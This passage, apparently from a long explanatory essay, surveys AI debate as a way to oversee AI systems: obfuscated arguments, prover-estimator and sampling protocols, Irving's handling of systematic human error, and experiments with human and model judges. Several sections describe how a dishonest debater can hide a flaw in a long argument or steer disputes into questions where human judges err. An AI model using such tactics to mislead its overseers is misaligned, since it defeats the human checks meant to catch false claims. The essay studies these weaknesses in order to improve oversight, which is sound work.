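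Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In two of the physics examples, about 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument. If the complete argument has 60 claims that must all be true, and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the conclusion is only about 55% likely. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only what a debater could have fully verified with its own resources. This is a much smaller class than PSPACE.

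### Confidence that experts cannot pass on

The physics debaters often had good reasons for their answers that they could not give to the judge. Barnes and Christiano think this is typical of experts. They argue that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

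An expert's concepts let her reason in a few steps where a layperson would need hundreds. She may trust those concepts because they have served her well, rather than because she derived them from something simpler. A physicist, for example, may see at once that a quantity is conserved and skip the calculation. In a debate, she must either persuade the judge to accept this shortcut or construct a much longer argument without it. If an opponent finds a mistake in the longer argument, the opponent has refuted an argument she didn't use to reach her conclusion.

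Like the research on expert intuition, this supports the second premise of the limit argument in the same qualified form. The physicist could perhaps explain her reasons over several months of teaching, but the judge has to decide today.

Barnes and Christiano suggested that researchers could either identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data, through proposals such as learning the prior. Most later debate theory has taken the first approach.

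### Prover-estimator debate

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published the current version in July 2026, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, after three of them found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks it is.
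2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the claim and compares this with his earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
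5. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and the two of them repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum, and the stakes rise in every round. If Bob starts with a false probability and Alice is honest, he must eventually contradict either himself or the human. When he does, Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

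An example shows why obfuscation stops working. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In the original recursive debate, Bob had to pick the false one and would fail nine times out of ten. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which is consistent with giving the main claim a probability of zero.

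Alice might choose a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She would do no better by saying that 90% is too high, which means Bob has beaten an argument without finding what was wrong with it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this generalizes. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not too much more computing power whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The number of subclaims in each round must stay small for this to hold, because the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

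Alice can attack Bob's probabilities by betting that they are too high or too low, even though he never gives reasons for them. This is a problem for the limit argument's third premise, that an adversarial protocol tests only what the parties can state and attack. Bob has to state a number, but he can keep his reasons to himself or have none. The test is only as good as the human's answer in the last round, because that answer alone settles the final bet.

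### What stability requires

The protocol protects the judge from all false arguments, but it accepts a true argument only if it is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 80 of 120 studies favour the drug. The claim is false only if at least 20 of those 80 are wrong. Even if the doubt is spread evenly across the 80, each must have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. By contrast, a proof that needs all of its 120 steps fails if one of them is wrong. Each step may have only a 1 in 120 chance of containing the error, so ρ is 120.

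The protocol therefore rejects some true claims. If Alice can support a true theorem only with a long chain of steps, each of them essential, she may lose even though both debaters know she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead submit mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and keep prover-estimator debate for vaguer matters. They think it reasonable to distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain human judgments.

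Newman's cumulative case does well by this standard. The sceptical judge who heard thirty independent considerations would change the verdict only if thirteen of them failed, so ρ is 30/13, or about 2.3. Such reasoning suits this protocol far better than a strict proof does, although Newman thought it too unwieldy for argument.

### Whether a learned prior has a stable argument

Suppose the conference colleague does have a file of 200 similar plans, of which 160 failed. Her claim that most such plans fail then divides into 200 subclaims about particular conferences. At least 60 of the 160 failures would have to be recorded wrongly before the claim became false, so ρ is about 2.7, and the organizer could check individual cases against the records. A prior that summarizes recorded cases is close to ideal for prover-estimator debate, but the records already made it arguable.

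Without the file, the colleague cannot meet the protocol's requirements. An honest prover has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. She may have forgotten the individual conferences and kept only the generalization, and an AI model that learned from billions of sentences may be in the same position. A human must also be able to settle the final subclaim, and nobody can do that for a conference that left no record.

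The subclaims must also support the conclusion reasonably independently of one another. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often people can find such evidence or recognize that it is independent. Newman worried about the same lack of independence among people who all believe something on one another's word. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Its post version warns that debate may not work on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

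Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it did not solve the examples in her original post. She thought it was easy to find things a model might know without having a compact, stable argument for them, and gave unsupervised translation as an example. A model might learn to translate a language from large amounts of text in that language, without ever seeing a translated sentence. It could correctly choose one reading of a phrase because that reading fits thousands of other passages slightly better than any alternative. Those passages are some evidence for the reading, but a judge who does not know the language cannot assess how well it fits any of them.

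In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way to find out how common the problem is. Two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, and the judge cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater may describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural, which is a matter of "research taste". Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that case.

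A verdict that rests on an opaque prior will therefore usually have no stable argument behind it, and an honest Alice who relies on such a prior will lose. For someone training an AI system, this is a safe failure, because the system only learns not to make claims it cannot support. The failure is more harmful in a court, where a claimant who loses for lack of a stable argument may have been telling the truth.

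### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last subclaim.

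Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers on a question support her. If most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of the 66 must be falsely listed, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false listing at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 of the 99, a single false listing could reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, but the protocol lets him object to the argument instead.

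If an argument has *d* levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, the probability of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels of 99 subclaims each and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64. At that rate, Bob would need 191 debates for a 95% chance of catching Alice, whereas checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments. These draws are checkable steps in the strict sense, and the conference organizer's random check is a special case. A schedule with 100 requirements has a ρ of 100, which gives the same 1 in 100 chance of finding a single clash.

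Bob needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. Prover-estimator debate works on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy in it depends on Alice's. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without access to how they reached them. They think it implausible that anyone could get the access required, which would be like reading the code behind a person's judgment. An unarguable prior is this kind of black box. In both protocols, the theory defines the correct answer to the last question as whatever the human says, so the theorems do not protect against errors in the human's background knowledge.

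### When the human at the end is wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a way to relax this assumption. Suppose people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that flags at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive the worst possible choice of errors.

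No debater could write out such a rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The protocol can query Cliff on whether he would flag a given question, and it resets him each time so that he cannot adapt his answers. It also tests him on a random sample of questions to check that he does not flag too many. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance.

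The share of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from the ones trained debaters end up asking them, and the two sets may be very different. If people get 1% of everyday questions wrong, debaters could learn to steer most of their disputes into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong most of the time. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know what the normal set looks like. The claim that people are rarely wrong remains an assumption for both sets.

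The cryptographer Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai objected that many important questions have no ground truth to compare with people's answers, so no experiment can measure how often people get them wrong.

Irving replied that researchers have roughly two options. In some cases people give more accurate answers when they have more time, more expertise or larger teams. Researchers can compare these answers with ordinary ones to get some idea of ε, provided they know which set of questions to use. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

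The first option would find errors caused by haste or ignorance, but it would miss any that the careful team shares with the hurried judge, including a false belief about how people or things usually behave. Irving gave an example of such an error in the discussion of prover-estimator debate. Many organizations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. A larger team that shared this optimism could spend a month on the question and still give the wrong answer. The second option produces a number unrelated to how often people are wrong.

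Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's rewriting. He compared the human judge to an oracle that can correctly answer whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate concerns one program, Bob can flag every question related to it, because these are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Alice then has little chance of winning unless she can prove the answer without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this comparison. The same problem applies to a dispute over whether a particular business partner would forge a signature. The human judgments relevant to that partner are a tiny fraction of all human judgments, so Bob could replace them all, and Alice would lose even if the judge's prior had been exactly right.

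## Whether hearing both sides corrects a wrong prior

The theorems about AI debate don't protect against a judge's false beliefs, but hearing the arguments might change those beliefs. The judge who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 might learn from the arguments that such claims are more common than she thought. Theorists have worked out when ideally rational people should come to agree, and several recent experiments have measured how much real judges change their beliefs.

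### Agreement between ideal reasoners

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* starts from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose that Alice and Bob are honest, reason perfectly and started with the same prior, but have since learned different things. Alice now puts the chance of extraterrestrial life at *p* and Bob puts it at *q*. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then *p* and *q* must be equal, even if neither knows the other's evidence. They can reach that point by taking turns announcing their estimates. Each revises after hearing the other's, and eventually the two estimates match.

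Aaronson proved that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring Alice's and Bob's estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For estimates within 0.1 of each other 95% of the time, 1/(δε²) is 2,000. The bound is the same however much they know, and each message can be as short as two bits. He had suspected that agreement might take an extremely long time, which would have explained why real people go on disagreeing.

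Aumann's prior is what a person believes before any experience, whereas a judge's prior in a particular case reflects a lifetime of it. The conference colleague's pessimism, for example, comes from twenty years of conferences. If the organizer would have become just as pessimistic after the same twenty years, the two could reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities, without the colleague ever explaining why this kind of plan fails. So people could still, in theory, pass on a prior that nobody can set out as checkable steps.

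But trials and debates don't meet the theorem's conditions. Advocates and AI debaters are trying to win, so a judge cannot assume they state their probabilities honestly. The theorem also requires each person to know how the other's estimate depends on what the other has seen, and the organizer hardly knows that about the colleague. Ideal reasoners also change their minds much more readily than people do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice gives 90%. After she tells him her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90% on average. In most real arguments, getting him to 10% would be a good result for her.

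Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption that everyone starts from the same prior. In this model, people exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some single prior, switch to that prior, and then continue much as Aaronson's Alice and Bob do. For two people and one question, on the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are guaranteed to be enough, where *D* is the number of possible states of the world. *D* doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact the question depends on, so 20 facts give about a million possible states and 100 give more than 10³⁰.

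That figure is an upper limit, so a better-designed conversation might be much shorter. Nayebi proves that the number of messages must grow with *D* only for a restricted class of protocols, in which, among other conditions, no single bit can change anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor. The minimum he proves for all protocols does not depend on *D*.

People who agree may still be wrong. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example with two coins. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the question is whether they landed the same way up. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%, so they agree at once and have nothing left to discuss, although together they know the answer.

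Frongillo and colleagues prove that people who agree are also accurate if their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. The accounts of two witnesses who saw the same van from the same corner are usually substitutes, whereas in the example of the two coins, each piece is worth more to someone who has the other. But "accurate" here means close to the estimate that Alice and Bob would reach by pooling everything they know. If they began with the same false prior, that estimate may be badly wrong too. Nayebi's procedure has people switch to a shared prior, but nothing in it ensures that this prior is accurate.

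### Disputing where a prior came from

Two judges who cannot argue for their priors might still argue about how they came to have them. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, contends that rational judges whose priors differ must disagree about where those priors came from. His example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite, and who attribute this to different priors.

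1. Imagine the first astronomer before she had any prior, wondering which one she would end up with. Hanson calls her beliefs at that stage a pre-prior.
2. If she is consistent, her actual prior is what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of which priors she and everyone else had received.
3. She must therefore treat the fact that she received a prior favouring a finite universe as evidence that the universe is finite. Once she has taken her own prior into account, she must treat her colleague's as no evidence at all.
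4. So she cannot also believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have given her his prior and him hers.

Ordinary explanations of why people differ make it hard to maintain that one's own outlook is more accurate than someone else's. If a tendency to optimism is partly genetic, chance decides which of two sisters inherits it, regardless of whether optimism is justified. The more pessimistic sister therefore has no reason to think her outlook is the more accurate one.

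The judge who starts at 1 to 1,000 is in the same position. To keep that prior, she must believe that its source tracks how often such claims are true better than the source of the second judge's 1 to 10. Perhaps she spent ten years on a court that heard such claims and later learned how they turned out. An opponent can question that factual statement. Hanson would class her experience as a difference in information rather than in priors, and by Aaronson's result, conversation should remove such differences. If she has nothing like it to offer, she has no good reason to prefer her prior to the second judge's.

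One objection is that someone who gave up every belief with an imperfect history would have nothing left to reason with. Even deciding that some process produces bad priors requires beliefs about that process, and those beliefs depend on priors too. This is a fair defence of keeping a prior that one cannot vouch for, but it doesn't explain why a judge should favour hers over an equally unsupported rival. The more serious limitation is that Hanson's argument shows only that the judges should not both keep their priors. They could settle on 1 to 100 and feel reasonable, even though one of them had been exactly right before.

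### What debate does to a judge's false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The researchers first asked each person to choose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. Each person then chose between two specific statements on the same subject, read a debate about them between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

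The study covered 507 people in five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, 92 people judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate. The number who answered correctly rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way.

Another 80 people acted as judges in a consultancy, in which a single AI system argued for one of the answers, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

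People who began with the false general belief improved most after hearing both sides. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right, while accuracy among the others rose from 62% to 70%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change is statistically significant by itself.

These false beliefs were also easy to argue about. In one debate about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights. The truthful debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde now had a name and a date, which is much more than the organizer gets from the colleague's remark about this kind of plan.

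In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus, to assess claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one.

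| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but those figures compare debate with consultancy. The mainstream figure is so large mainly because consultancy made those judges worse, and the sceptical figure is not statistically significant.

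The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Someone who believed firmly in masks could easily misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study is good evidence that debate can help people of either outlook judge particular claims, but these results do not show whether it changed anyone's outlook.

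The judges' confidence mattered more. Among people who were initially wrong, 62% of those who were not very confident switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 50% of those who were moderately confident and 33% of those who were strongly confident. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. If a debate gives the truth a likelihood ratio of 4, someone who was 60% sure of the wrong answer drops to 27% and changes sides, while someone who was 90% sure drops only to 69% and keeps the wrong answer. Both have responded correctly to the evidence. A second debate with new and equally strong evidence would change the more confident person's mind too, but people who are very sure of something false may not stay for it.

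### When the judge is a language model

AI judges responded to debate much less predictably than people did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, most of the models already knew many of the facts, so they started with high accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it lowered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers also gave some models a false general belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with the false belief fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Hearing both sides moved this model slightly further towards whichever prior it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%, but it was still usually wrong.

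A model told to hold a belief may not treat it as a real one. The models were told to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might have given more weight to one instruction than the other. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. Their models, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

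*Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that some of the mixed results arise because debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information and less when the judge must revise an existing belief. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI judges benefited considerably from debates about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In experiments without a hidden text, debate has often done no better than asking the judge directly. If this explanation is right, debate is weakest when the judge starts with a wrong prior.

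### Panels of judges

A jury might correct an individual juror's false belief, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments* includes several tests of whether groups help. The best method for human judges, and the simplest, grouped three people who had read the same debate and combined their votes. Majority voting raised group accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%.

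In another version of the experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. The benefit of having more people came from combining their separate verdicts.

AI judges sometimes did worse after a discussion. In one set of tests, every panel consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given a true general belief in their instructions and the others a false one. During discussion in three-judge panels, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minorities switched more often even though they had reported slightly more confidence beforehand.

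Requiring a unanimous verdict made this worse. Under that rule, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. American criminal juries generally have to be unanimous too, but twelve people may not behave like three copies of one model.

Panels that mixed models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, correct minorities yielded to the majority 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The results for three-judge panels went in the same direction, but the difference could be due to chance. Because the mixed panels also included different made-up personal backgrounds, the experiment cannot show whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped.

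### Confidence in wrong answers

Judges also have priors about whoever is advising them. Many people now expect an AI model to be right about most things. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how people with this expectation check a model's work. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

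After doing research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants finished with 73% or 74% accuracy, depending on whether they received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. They would have done just as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research.

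The participants' prior was sensible, since the model was right three times out of four. Their mistake was in how they interpreted their research. One participant reasoned that the AI must be correct because nothing online specifically disputed its answer. Finding no dispute is good evidence only if a search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose that 20 minutes of research by a non-expert contradicts one wrong answer in five and never a right one. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which should raise confidence from 75% to only 79%.

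This experiment did not involve debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who read a short argument for each answer and could also question a model were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model. The model alone scored 75%. Neither side replied to the other's argument, so these results are a poor guide to longer debates in which they do.

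Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages than those who ended up wrong. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they already knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy improves accuracy without testing any arguments, and it fails whenever the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know. Debate at least makes deference harder, because the judge hears two answers.

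Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that hearing two answers did not help judges much. They had 369 people judge AI-written debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to rely on facts from the story. The judges read only the debate. In most debates, one side's speeches contained features designed to sway the judge, but these favoured the true and false sides equally often.

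Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. Speaking order may not fully explain the gap, because each story kept the same order throughout and the truthful debater may have happened to speak first in the two easier stories. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

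High confidence was a much better sign of being right in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*. People whose confidence after the debate was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample. The questions may explain the difference, since a debate about supersonic aircraft can supply a fact that settles the matter, whereas a detective story leaves the judge to decide how a given fact bears on someone's guilt.

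The explanations that Liu and colleagues collected fit this account. The 56 people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the 38 who relied on a suspect's manner or conduct were right 29% of the time. The second group used a background generalization about how guilty people behave, and hearing the opposing argument did not lead them to abandon it. The comparison is rough because physical evidence featured mostly in the two stories that judges found easier.

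### From one belief to a whole outlook

Someone who learns about Concorde may correct one answer without changing their other beliefs about aviation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested for this by asking 89 people a question, showing them a debate about it, and then asking a related question. For example, a participant might read a debate about US policy in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed the participant's general belief, the second answer should improve too.

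Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The likely range for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so it is compatible with guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% people scored on the question they had heard debated. That comparison is also very imprecise, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points one way to 13 the other. It is therefore still unclear whether correcting one belief improves the background knowledge behind it, even for a general belief as simple as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

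Many disputes involve a much broader outlook, as when people watched the same police chase in *Scott v. Harris* and disagreed about how dangerous it was. The Forecasting Research Institute examined such a dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe collapse. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

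This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, so participants had no judge to persuade and less reason to try to win the argument. Even so, neither group moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the typical forecast was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, or odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830. The sceptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 200 to reach the worried group's forecast.

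The participants also looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. The answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. The disagreement resembled one of Newman's cumulative cases, because the participants could say what would change their forecasts, but no single answer would change them much.

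The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a typical forecast of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong. The group was also small, at 22 people, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed, so less committed people might have moved further.

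In 2025 the institute checked the near-term forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament in which superforecasters and specialists had also disagreed about the danger from AI. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. But the people who made the most accurate near-term forecasts were about as worried about the long term as the rest.

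## Judging an expert whose reasons cannot be followed

The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad on file, so it could find out who had been right by waiting for the result, without following anyone's reasoning. This suggests a reply to the fourth premise of the limit argument, that the judge has no other way to test a prior. Perhaps the judge can test the person who holds it. The organizer can't inspect the twenty years of conferences behind the colleague's remark that this kind of plan usually fails, but might still learn how often she has been right.

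### Whether trust needs evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs such evidence. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, now called reductionism, a hearer needs positive grounds for trusting a speaker. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern defender of this requirement, expects people to watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but not to investigate everyone they meet.

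Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what they hear and understand unless they have a stronger reason not to. C. A. J. Coady supports default trust by pointing out how little testimony anyone has ever checked. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less sure that people have so little evidence for trusting testimony. Small children mostly hear about things that they and the speaker can both see, such as a toy under the piano, so they may collect good evidence that people tend to talk about what they know.

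A judge with two rival experts doesn't need to settle this dispute. Suppose one engineer says that a defect made a tyre burst and another says that the owner misused it. Default trust entitles a juror to believe either of them, but she can't believe both. She needs a reason to prefer one, which a reductionist would have asked for anyway. Goldman concludes that default principles are "of no help whatever" here.

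John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons and could not assess them if she had them. He still thought she could gain knowledge this way. Goldman replied that she can have other reasons to trust the expert. A juror who doesn't know why an engineer thinks a tyre was defective may still have grounds for thinking that his reasons are good. If that reply works, it matters a great deal for unarguable priors, because the juror's grounds don't depend on the engineer being able to explain himself.

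### What a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way to find out whether it is true, and exoteric if she has. "The wear on this tyre shows underinflation" is esoteric for most jurors, whereas "this witness works mainly for tyre manufacturers" is exoteric. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice is also badly placed to say how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts themselves and lists five sources of it:

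- how well each expert argues for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
- whether either has an interest or a bias
- their track records, meaning their past answers scored against what turned out to be true

An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A juror can use that information without knowing anything about cancer. It helps less when both experts have something to gain, as they often do in court, where each side usually pays its own expert.

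Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because a second expert's agreement further supports a claim only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when she is wrong. Suppose the first expert is four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the second agrees with her. If he would have agreed 80% of the time whether she was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio stays at 4. If he would have agreed 80% of the time when she was right but only 40% of the time when she was wrong, it doubles to 8. Goldman proves the general point, using the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence however many of them there are.

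### Winning the argument

An adversarial protocol mainly shows the judge one of the five sources, performance in argument. A judge who can follow the arguments may be persuaded by their content, but Goldman is more interested in what a judge can learn without following them. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, while the rival never answers hers, the judge can't tell whether the answers are good. But he may infer that the first expert knows more about the subject, and from this that she is probably right.

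Goldman admits that speed and polish are weak signs of knowledge, since lawyers can coach a witness. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where there is a market for it. Each side in a lawsuit can interview several experts and hire the most convincing one, so a witness's confident manner may have more to do with how they were chosen than with the quality of their science.

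The inference also fails if neither party knows more than the other. In several of the AI debates described earlier, the debaters were two copies of the same model, so the one that argued better did not know more. It must have had the side that was easier to defend, or been lucky. True claims are often easier to defend, but not when the truth depends on something a debater cannot put into words. In Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, the honest debater knows that the other side's proof has a flaw but can't find it. A judge who scored rebuttals would count that against the honest debater. The conference colleague would also do badly against an optimist with ten fluent reasons why the plan will work.

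### How a novice can check a track record

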